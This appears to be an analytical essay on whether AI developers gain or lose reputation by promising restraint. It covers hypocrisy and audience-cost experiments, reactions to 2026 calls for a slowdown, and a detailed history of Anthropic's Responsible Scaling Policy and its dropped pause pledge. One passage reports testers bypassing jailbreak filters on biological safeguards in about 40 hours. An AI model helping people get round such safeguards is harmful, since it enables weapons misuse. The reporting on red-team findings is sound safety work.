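Fast-growing revenue also raises the cost of waiting. In a hypothetical case, a developer that earns $50 billion a year and expects a new model to increase that by a fifth would lose nearly $200 million in sales for each week of delay. That is many times the highest estimate for the cost of the compute that OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. The same growth makes the company better able to afford a delay, unless it has already promised the money to its suppliers.

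Both companies were also preparing to go public when OpenAI announced its August slowdown. Axios pointed out that their different responses to risk could put them on different release schedules just as investors were comparing them. A developer about to go public has a strong reason to avoid a long delay, but also a reason to avoid another break-in, which could worry investors more. Short pauses after an incident may therefore be easier to justify to shareholders than long pauses to prevent a danger that has not yet appeared.

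OpenAI has since delayed its listing, which gives it more time before it must answer to public shareholders. But it still has to pay for its data centres, and private investors also expect a return.

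## Does announcing restraint help or harm a developer's reputation?

Psychologists and political scientists have measured how much credit politicians, ordinary people and companies outside AI gain by taking a public stand, and how much they lose by going back on it. The evidence about AI developers is much thinner and consists mainly of what people said and did in 2026.

### Credit for taking a stand

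Condemning bad behaviour improves people's reputations mainly when others can't see how they behave themselves. In the first of five studies in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017), 619 participants read about situations such as a student cheating on a take-home exam, and then rated one of the characters. They liked and trusted a character more for condemning the misconduct, but only if they had no information about that character's own conduct. A second study found that condemning the behaviour improved a person's reputation more than claiming not to engage in it.

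The third study measured how participants judged characters once their misconduct was known. All the characters had done the same thing, such as downloading music illegally, but some had condemned it beforehand, some had falsely denied doing it, and some had said nothing. On a 100-point scale, participants gave those who had said nothing an average of about 45, the liars 36 and the hypocrites 32. A replication with 338 participants confirmed that liars and hypocrites fare much worse than people who stay silent, but it had too few participants to tell whether hypocrites fare worse than liars.

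Admitting the behaviour removed the penalty. Participants thought no worse of people who condemned something but admitted doing it than of people who did it and kept quiet. In the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, Jordan calls this forgiveness striking. Confessing to an unrelated wrong did not help, which suggests that people object to being misled and don't reward candour in general.

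Companies face a similar penalty. In *Corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) ran three experiments on companies whose conduct contradicted their stated policies on social responsibility. Consumers saw these companies as hypocritical and thought less of them. The impression of hypocrisy was stronger when the company had published its policy before the misconduct rather than after it. A developer that publishes a safety policy years in advance risks this stronger reaction if it later breaks the policy.

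In one later experiment, 156 British adults read the environmental goals of a fictional construction equipment maker, and about half also read that the company had spent money to block action on climate change. The resulting impression of hypocrisy lowered their interest in buying from the company by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, in working for it by 0.85, and in investing in it by 0.7. The same could happen to a developer that advertises its concern for safety while lobbying against safety laws.

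A good reputation can increase the damage when news contradicts a company's claims. In another experiment, 450 people read about either Clorox, which the researchers described as having an excellent reputation, or Monsanto, which they described as having a very poor one. Compared with reading no such news, reading news that contradicted the company's own report increased perceived hypocrisy more for Clorox than for Monsanto. It made no measurable difference whether the company had worked against its goals or had merely failed to make progress on them. Some earlier research found the opposite, that a good reputation reduces the damage, so this result needs repeating.

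A reputation for skill can also make a broken commitment more damaging to a company. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judge a competent person's hypocrisy more harshly because they see it as deliberate and self-interested, even when the competence is unrelated to the broken principle. People who admire a developer's engineers may therefore doubt that it missed a safety deadline by accident.

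### The penalty for a broken promise

Political scientists have studied broken commitments mostly through threats of war. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down loses support at home, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, was the first to measure it directly, using experiments in opinion surveys. Backing down reduced a president's approval by 16 percentage points, and most people who disapproved objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

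A developer that promises not to train a model and then trains it breaks a promise not to act. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested how 2,226 people recruited online reacted to broken promises not to act and to broken threats to act. Participants read that one country had invaded another. The president either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops, and then either followed through or did the opposite. Some participants who read about a reversal also learned that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the change.

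| What the president announced | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Sending troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Sending troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Staying out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing separates the penalty for inconsistency from people's views about the war. Presidents lost 22 points for dropping a threat (29% against 51%) and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out (41% against 53%). New information reduced the 12-point loss to a 2-point difference that could easily be chance, and it turned the 22-point loss into a gain of 14.

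That gain may not be typical. In 2012, Levendusky and Horowitz tested the same excuse for dropping a threat. Levy and colleagues report that approval in that study was 39% for a president who backed down citing new information and 33% for one who never got involved, but the difference was not statistically significant. A good reason clearly reduces the penalty for backing down, but it is less certain that it leaves a leader more popular than one who stayed out from the start.

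Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why breaking a promise to stay out hurt a president less than backing down from a threat. People were somewhat more likely to assume that a president who changed course and sent troops had learned something new. They may also have understood "we will stay out" to mean "for now", whereas the threat specified exactly what would trigger intervention.

### What the experiments predict for developers

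The second reason matters for safety policies because many of them specify a trigger. A developer that promises to stop training if a model passes a particular test has less room to change course than one that says it has no plans to build a certain kind of model, because everyone can tell what would break the promise. That precision makes the promise more useful for safety, but probably also riskier for the developer's reputation. The penalty for breaking it might therefore be closer to 22 points than to 12, even though the developer promised restraint.

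Whether a promise pays then depends on how likely the developer is to break it. Suppose a developer gains 5 points of approval for as long as it keeps a promise, and ends up 12 points worse off than if it had said nothing once it breaks it. If *q* is the chance of breaking the promise, the expected gain is

5(1 − *q*) − 12*q*

which is positive as long as *q* is below 29%. If the developer can point to new information and loses only 2 points, the promise pays as long as *q* is below 71%. (The 5 is invented, and the 12 and the 2 are borrowed from the experiment with presidents.) An audience that readily accepts excuses therefore makes it worthwhile to promise things one will probably not do, and such promises then deserve less trust.

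Evidence that a model is less dangerous than expected would be a better excuse for breaking a promise than a rival's progress. Such evidence would resemble the new information in the experiment, whereas anyone making a promise in a competitive industry can foresee that competitors will advance. The researchers also told participants as a fact that the information had arrived and that experts agreed. A developer would have to persuade people of both, and those people know that it profits from changing its mind.

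The hypocrisy studies suggest that a developer can also limit the damage by admitting the inconsistency from the start. A developer that warns about fast development while developing fast resembles the characters in those studies who condemned what they did themselves. Saying openly that it is racing and thinks the race dangerous should hurt its reputation less than implying that it holds back. Amodei did roughly this in September 2026 when he included his own company among those that had to slow down.

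Candour may also harm a developer's reputation, though. In an article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers described their studies of people who take qualified moral positions, such as that lying is sometimes acceptable. They concluded that hypocrisy harms a person's standing but that admitting to a qualified position harms it more. If the same is true of companies, a developer that promises to pause only if its rivals do would get less credit than one that promises to pause whatever happens, even though the second promise is harder to keep and so more likely to be broken.

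These predictions apply only loosely to AI, and the direction of the effects is probably a better guide than their size. The participants had no stake in what they read, but an investor's money or an engineer's career depends on what a developer does. Participants also learned about the breach immediately and with certainty, while outsiders may discover a skipped safety test late and disagree about whether the policy required it. Finally, researchers measured opinions minutes after people had read a short text, whereas a developer's reputation builds up over years and many events.

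### Customers and staff

No controlled evidence appears to show that customers buy more from an AI developer because it has promised to develop slowly. Customers do have reasons to value some kinds of safety. For example, a company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts might pay more for a supplier with a record of careful testing. But delaying the next model protects everyone, including other developers' customers, so a customer who chooses the slower developer gives up a better product for a benefit it would receive anyway. The popularity of DALL·E 2's less restricted competitors is weak evidence that customers choose the product they prefer over the developer's restraint.

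A developer's staff know much more than outsiders do about what it does. A survey of 3,410 employees in various industries found that people were more inclined to leave when their company did more for outsiders than for its own workers, partly because they saw this as hypocritical. A second dataset linked the same imbalance to actual departures. Neither dataset covered safety promises, but both suggest that a company's public good works can alienate employees who see how it behaves internally.

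Anthropic's reputation for caution has not kept worried staff quiet. Jacob Coxon, a scientist who left the company in September 2026, warned that the people building AI knew it "could kill us all" within the decade. Hours later, another Anthropic employee agreed and put the chance above 10%, according to the US news site TheWrap. In the preceding months, staff who left other AI companies had issued similar warnings.

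These departures could be a side effect of the reputation. A company that says AI may be catastrophic will attract people who believe it, and they may be the first to leave if they think it is moving too fast. Losing them would hurt the company, but it might never have hired them without that reputation. The cases of two outspoken employees are not enough to show whether Anthropic gains or loses staff overall. Much better evidence would come from comparing a developer's job acceptances and resignations before and after it changes its policy, and comparing both with its rivals' figures.

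Staff may also influence what a developer announces. According to TheWrap, the warnings probably helped prompt Amodei's call for a slower pace, which came within days of them. In his essay, Amodei gave two other reasons: the growing ability of AI systems to help build their successors and the break-in at Hugging Face. If the warnings did play a part, the call was partly an attempt to keep the trust of current staff.

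### Investors

The best-known argument that announcing restraint benefits a developer concerns investors. When Amodei made his call, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that year at a target valuation of $2 trillion. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told TheWrap that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". In her view, an essay like Amodei's strengthens that credibility, and a company that sells itself on safety has to say something when people are afraid.

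This is one analyst's opinion, and the $2 trillion target does not support it. Investors may want Anthropic's shares because its revenue is growing, and the target does not show how much they would pay for caution. TheWrap itself offered another explanation, that a call to slow down lowers Wall Street's expectations of how fast Anthropic will advance. A company about to go public would welcome that, because lower expectations are easier to meet.

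In an interview released on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment" to go public given everything happening with safety, and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. Postponing a share sale is stronger evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay, since early investors and staff must wait longer to sell. But it doesn't settle the question, because a company might well postpone a sale after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in in the hope of a better share price, whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

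Stock prices could eventually provide a proper test of how announcing restraint affects a developer's reputation. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, researchers can compare the price just before and after an unexpected announcement, allowing for wider market movements. They would need several such announcements, because other news often arrives on the same day. Alphabet and Meta are already publicly traded, but AI models are only part of their business, so the effect would be harder to detect in their share prices.

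### How rivals and critics received the September calls

Three of Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Altman followed in the early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a slower pace, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

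The endorsements show that calling for restraint did not make Amodei an outcast in his industry, but they also reduced what he could gain from it. A developer stands out for its caution only while its rivals sound less cautious, and by that evening the heads of four leading companies sounded much alike. Customers or recruits who cared about caution would have to judge each company by what it did.

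Three of the four companies gave up little by agreeing. People can at least check whether OpenAI lets in the outside evaluators it promised. Musk and Hassabis made no such promise in their posts, and Hassabis said the details still needed working through. The first of Jordan's studies suggests that statements like these can still improve a company's image because most people cannot see how fast it is developing its unreleased models. By the same reasoning, permanent outside evaluators should make a company's image depend less on its statements and more on its conduct.

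Many people suspected the developers of self-interest. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules in their own favour. Doctorow and Horowitz, two critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

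The strength of this charge depends on the rule. A requirement to pay for permanent evaluators would burden a small company more than a large one, so established developers might welcome it even if they cared nothing about safety. A limit on how capable the strongest models may be would hold back the leaders first and give followers time to catch up, so a leader's support for it would be hard to explain by self-interest. A limit on everyone's speed could keep each company in its current place. A self-interested motive would not make the danger less real, but it is a reason to judge a proposal by its details rather than by who supports it.

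Sacks proposed a fair test of sincerity, but a developer could pass it and still not win over critics like him. On the same day, he and other influential figures in Silicon Valley were arguing that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up. A company that slowed down alone would be accused of helping China rather than of regulatory capture.

Others doubted that the companies would keep to a slower pace even if they meant it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked whether the call was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. It contrasted scientists, who agreed on limits for DNA research at the Asilomar conference in 1975, with commercial rivals, who rarely hold back. Its example was Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. The comparison supports scepticism about promises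 that nobody checks, but it does not show that the September calls were insincere, since a company can mean what it says and later give way to pressure.

### Officials

The most powerful officials were dismissive. President Trump said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that whoever wins with AI wins. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China. TheWrap reported both remarks. In the short run, the call won Anthropic no goodwill from the people best placed to help or hurt it, and may have lost it some.

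Other politicians were moving the opposite way. Some wanted to go much further than Amodei, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Berkowitz reported that, 51 days before the elections, legislators were pressing Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with the threat. Berkowitz also suggested that putting safety before growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

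Different officials therefore react differently when a developer announces restraint. The announcement may irritate an administration that wants speed and please members of Congress who want limits, and an election can change which of them matters more. A developer can also gain from a stance that pleases no one, if it leads to a mild rule instead of a severe one. Nobody can yet tell whether this happened in September, because the bills might have failed without any action by the industry.

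### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic had already learned earlier in 2026 that a safety stance can hurt a developer politically. It had a contract with the US Defense Department, awarded in 2025 and worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

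When Anthropic held to its position at the end of February, the penalty was much larger than the loss of one contract. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as with the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

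Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company unlawfully for its public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the government could impose such a penalty. Even a company that eventually wins may lose cautious contractors to other suppliers while the case is pending.

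The public responded more favorably, and in the days after the order Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. This is the clearest sign so far that some consumers will reward a developer for standing by a limit. But downloads of a free app are a weak measure of how much business a developer gains. Some people may have downloaded Claude to protest against the government or OpenAI, and others because they had just heard of it. The chart also doesn't measure how many people kept using Claude or paid for it.

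The dispute is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a developer that slowed down. Anthropic's limits denied one customer certain uses of an existing model. The company could keep training stronger models at full speed, and its other customers lost nothing. A pause would make every customer wait for better models, and it would be harder to explain than a refusal to help with mass surveillance, which people can picture and many already oppose. A developer might therefore get less public sympathy for a pause than Anthropic did for its limits.

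A long pause could carry more or less political risk than the dispute did. Officials who fear losing to China might see the pause as a threat to national security, and the dispute shows how far they may go against a company that frustrates them. But a developer that pauses does not defy any particular department's demands, and the government can still use its existing models.

### The wider public

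The public seemed receptive to restraint in September. Berkowitz described people as panicked by predictions of doom and noted that data centres had become unpopular. But people who fear AI don't necessarily trust a company that warns about it. Someone who hears a chief executive say his industry's products could be catastrophic may admire his honesty or wonder why he is still making them.

Surveys could distinguish these reactions. Researchers could show people the same developer with an absolute promise to pause, a conditional one or none, and then describe any promise as kept, broken without explanation or broken because of new evidence. Surveying potential customers, engineers and investors separately would show whether they react differently. The experiment would cost far less than a week's delay in training, and it would provide evidence about AI developers themselves rather than about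 presidents and makers of construction equipment.

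## What did Anthropic's commitment to pause gain and cost it?

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It publicly withdrew the promise in February 2026, without ever having announced a pause under it. Some people had relied on the promise, so the case offers more direct evidence of how people react to a broken promise of restraint than experiments with imaginary presidents and companies do.

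### What the first policy promised

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed the security it would need before training an ASL-3 model and the further safeguards it would need before releasing one.

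On the second page, Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outstripped its ability to meet these requirements. It would test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute, grew fourfold. The tests would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the dangerous level were 600 units, for example, the tests would give a warning from 100. A model that passed at 90 would be tested again by 360, leaving Anthropic time to stop. Anthropic would pause training if the safeguards were not ready. If a model had already reached the dangerous level, staff would lock away its weights and executives would consider deleting them.

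Other passages made the promise look serious. Anthropic expected "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and said it would manage its finances to be able to afford a pause. It also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

Anthropic left itself two ways out. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold itself accountable, though Anthropic expected most changes to be small. The company could also imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development made a global catastrophe imminent and AI could help with defence. Anthropic would then consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible.

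### METR's escape clause

A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, which had advised Anthropic on its policy, explained the general idea behind such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR recommended a much broader exception because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. A developer could continue in some circumstances if it believed that the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

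To take this exit, the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that "their scaling is no longer safe". It would have to say that the danger was immediate and that its own systems were part of it. METR also wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks of AI, and thanked Karnofsky for help with the framing and language.

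Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That describes METR's proposal well, but not the first version of Anthropic's policy. In that version, Anthropic mentioned a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe and rejected rivals' models as an excuse. By the second version, Anthropic had added a clause closer to METR's. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

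### Why people thought the promise was firm

Anthropic drew attention to its commitment to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called the commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". As late as March 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

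Outsiders understood Anthropic's policy as a commitment to pause under certain conditions. A LessWrong post, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, suggested that "Conditional Pause Commitments" would be a better name for such policies. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US group that studies the social effects of AI, summarised the pledge as meaning that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, it "would stop building them". That people understood the policy this way is not an argument against changing it.

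The promise earned Anthropic early praise. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, ranked Anthropic best of all AI companies on responsible capability scaling in 2023, according to *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS. IAPS itself called the policy a commendable first step but found that it fell short of several practices the British government recommended.

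The most detailed evidence of how staff presented the policy comes from a comment under Karnofsky's article by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. He says this was their answer when he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding that it would not push AI capabilities forward. Most of these conversations were private. In a public one, a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy.

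Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had been explaining what the policy said, not predicting that nobody would change it. Habryka compared this to a website's owners telling a worried user that they have committed never to share private messages, then changing the privacy policy a week later and sharing them. The comparison is fair because, although Hubinger described the text accurately, someone asking when a company will pause also wants to know whether the rule will still be in force when it would require a pause.

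### Earlier changes

Anthropic had revised the policy several times before it dropped the promise:

| Version | In force from | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Same promise, with more flexible testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Higher thresholds, with some safeguards still undefined |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Weaker security requirements, according to critics |
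| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of rivals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Four further revisions |

In version 2.0, according to Anthropic's change log, the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. A model's early ability to replicate itself would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, because the company now thought this ability did not require them. There were reasonable arguments for each change, but each also gave the company more room for judgement.

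Critics objected most to how Anthropic handled ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define that level, including the tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. By then it had described in broad terms which abilities would require ASL-4, but it had not published the warning tests and was still leaving the details of the safeguards to "a future update".

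An Anthropic spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was out of date and that the 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company was therefore following the policy then in force. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in the summary of changes on its website. Critics argued that a promise does little to restrict a company that can rewrite it before it falls due.

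### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It moved strong safeguards against the most dangerous models into the recommendations, which it said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

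Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about danger, but found itself in the grey zone that Karnofsky describes. Longer studies did not help much, because stronger models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

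The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review a report if it leaves out important information and covers models that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must say so and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

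These are real obligations, but they mostly require Anthropic to explain its actions, whereas the old ones required it to act. The previous version's escape clause applied only if another developer had passed a threshold without proper safeguards or was about to. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to do so unless it has a clear lead, so the change is hard to describe as a use of that clause.

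### What the commitment gained

Karnofsky's account of the benefits is the most detailed one available, but he has a stake in the policy. He helped METR develop the idea, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and led the rewrite. He thinks the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help). Researchers prioritized the Constitutional Classifier filters largely because the policy required protection against jailbreaks, and other departments helped because they knew the leadership wanted it.

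Outside tests give partial support. Readers of Karnofsky's post noted that the UK AI Security Institute took months to develop a universal jailbreak, which works on many requests. Habryka thought someone who wanted the answer to a single question could get past any company's safeguards in about ten hours. His example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover at the time, and he accepted that he might be wrong. Researchers who had tested the filters replied that they later found a way around the biological safeguards in roughly 40 hours, and that Anthropic fixed the flaw after they reported it.

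Forty hours would not stop a group prepared to spend months on a weapon, though its repeated attempts might expose it. The filters have therefore made misuse harder, by an uncertain amount. These tests don't show that Anthropic would have built weaker filters without the policy. OpenAI later introduced similar filters under a framework it adopted after Anthropic's. The policy may have helped there too, or both companies may have responded to the same danger.

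The gain in openness is easier to check. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it believed they were good enough. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, staff who later proposed changes often heard that the company would have to explain them in the next update. Having to explain changes discourages careless ones without forbidding any. But regular risk reports began only with version 3.0, so a company can evidently publish them without promising to pause.

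The policy also spread to other companies and governments, though its commitment to pause spread less readily. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, who do not work for Anthropic, say such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic describes these laws as requiring developers to create and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and Karnofsky says none of them comes close to requiring a pause.

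### What Karnofsky says it cost

Karnofsky's most serious complaint is that the promise pressured staff to underestimate danger. The policy's CBRN-4 threshold covered models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and its AI R&D-5 threshold covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing both within two years. Crossing either would have required security against theft by states, which in Karnofsky's view would have meant something close to a pause.

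Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines would therefore have greatly harmed the company. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements.

This admission deserves some weight because it does not flatter his employer. It also explains why the policy worked better at ASL-3, since a rule is most likely to distort the test that triggers it when obeying the rule is very expensive. In May 2025, Anthropic declared, on uncertain evidence, that a model might be dangerous. That meant installing filters and tightening security, at what the company called reasonable cost. The same uncertainty about CBRN-4 could have meant a long halt.

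But the pressure also suggests that some people at Anthropic thought the board might keep the promise even when it became inconvenient. Otherwise, nobody would have had much reason to shade a test result. Dropping the promise removes one reason to call a dangerous model safe, but a frank report could still worry customers or investors. The company has also now committed to doing less if a report finds danger.

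The second drawback was that staff spent effort on targets that were unclear or out of reach. Some employees thought ASL-3 security should stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing a model, while others had a more modest aim. Karnofsky considers the stricter aim unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic would probably have met the modest one without some of the controls it built. For ASL-4, staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope that they would not need the full standard soon. Karnofsky says the urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared.

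Karnofsky also feared a backlash. People given a demand that seems unreasonable may satisfy its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to dislike safety work in general. He therefore wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". This is a sensible way to choose between measures a company is willing to take, but it doesn't show how much pain the company should accept. The backlash is also a fear about the future, and he gives no example of it from Anthropic.

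Some of these costs were foreseeable. Karnofsky says that when he first promoted such policies, he already thought security against states would be unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He supported including it anyway because it was desirable, and he thought companies might object to targets they could not meet and people could work something out later. Yet in March 2025, a month after he began pushing for the rewrite, Anthropic published a version of its policy that called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The ASL-4 safeguards were still largely undefined, so the claim was not clearly false, but readers would not have known that the person leading the work doubted it.

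### The critics' case

The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had scaled back its safety commitments, and TIME reported that it was dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn and told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The change did reverse the 2023 wording, in which Anthropic had rejected that kind of comparison with rivals.

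Many critics accepted the decision itself. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He did not want the company to pause merely because it had said it would, but he wanted people to hold it responsible for making a promise it should never have made. He had told employees for years that they could not secure their models against states, and he says they dismissed him and told him to defer to the company's security chief.

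He also thinks the promise misled people about the wider situation. Some of those he spoke to wanted the United States to build powerful AI before China did. When he objected that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known that preventing the theft was not possible.

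Habryka's broadest criticism is of the AI safety movement. He argues that around 2023 its members could have pressed governments to slow AI immediately, but many instead worked on tests that would show when a model was dangerous, and on getting companies and governments to promise to slow down if it was. In his view this plan has failed, because the tests are inconclusive and nobody is bound to act on them. A reader who had disagreed with him about such policies conceded that Habryka's view had held up better.

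Much of this is true, but "failed" is too strong given what has happened since. A threshold set in advance probably helped delay OpenAI's Astra model. It is also hard to know whether a campaign for immediate limits would have done better. Hubinger agreed that people should now expect less from these policies, because their success had always depended on governments making them law.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, asked whether Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its policy to dismiss critics, attract staff who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary promises while governments were considering stricter rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, admitted that staff had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he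 disputed the point about regulation, saying that companies trying out such rules were meant to make it easier for governments to adopt them.

METR's Chris Painter liked the new emphasis on published risk reports, but he worried that danger could now increase gradually without any single moment that would set off an alarm. This seems a stronger objection than the complaint that Anthropic changed its mind. A company has to make a decision when it reaches a threshold, but it can publish a report every few months that describes slightly more risk each time without ever having to stop.

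### Why Anthropic did not wait

Anthropic could have kept the promise until it required a pause, in case better safeguards arrived first. Karnofsky argues against this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, and that staff could not sensibly follow both a roadmap of achievable goals and a list of requirements they did not expect to meet. The decision might also come quite soon, and if Anthropic dropped the rule then, other developers would learn that they could discard a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

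He also doubted that using the escape clause would alarm the public as METR had intended. If Anthropic announced that its work was no longer safe and nothing happened, rivals would learn that such announcements have no consequences. He preferred that they see what he called "a principled revision".

Changing the commitment early was more honest than changing it late, and several of Anthropic's critics gave it credit for that. Rivals may have seen a principled revision, or they could just as easily have concluded that the company best known for its caution had given up a promise because of competition, which is close to what Anthropic said. Karnofsky replies that no leading developer would slow down much because of such a policy, so admitting this loses little. He hopes companies will compete over the quality of their risk reports and roadmaps instead of the strictness of their promises.

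Karnofsky gives a similar answer about governments. Officials might conclude that companies' talk about safety means little, or that governments cannot leave safety to companies. He thinks both conclusions are largely true and sees no value in a policy that hides them. This is a good defence of telling the truth in 2026, but it also implies that Anthropic's earlier statements gave officials a less accurate picture.

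Finally, he objects to treating every loosened commitment as a disgrace. He writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change policies in general. He cites the year it took to produce version 3.0 as proof that Anthropic cannot revise its policy whenever it likes. Since then, Anthropic has issued four more versions in less than five months. Revision has clearly become easier, though the number of versions does not show whether they made the policy stricter or looser.

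### Did Anthropic's reputation suffer?

The change did no visible commercial damage. Anthropic later announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale. Investors may not have cared about the promise, or may have welcomed its removal, since a company whose own policy cannot force it to pause is a safer investment in the short run.

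Its popularity with consumers is harder to interpret, because the dispute with the Defense Department peaked within days of the new policy. Publicity from the dispute sent Claude to the top of Apple's app chart and could easily have hidden any loss of goodwill over the RSP, which probably few ordinary users had read.

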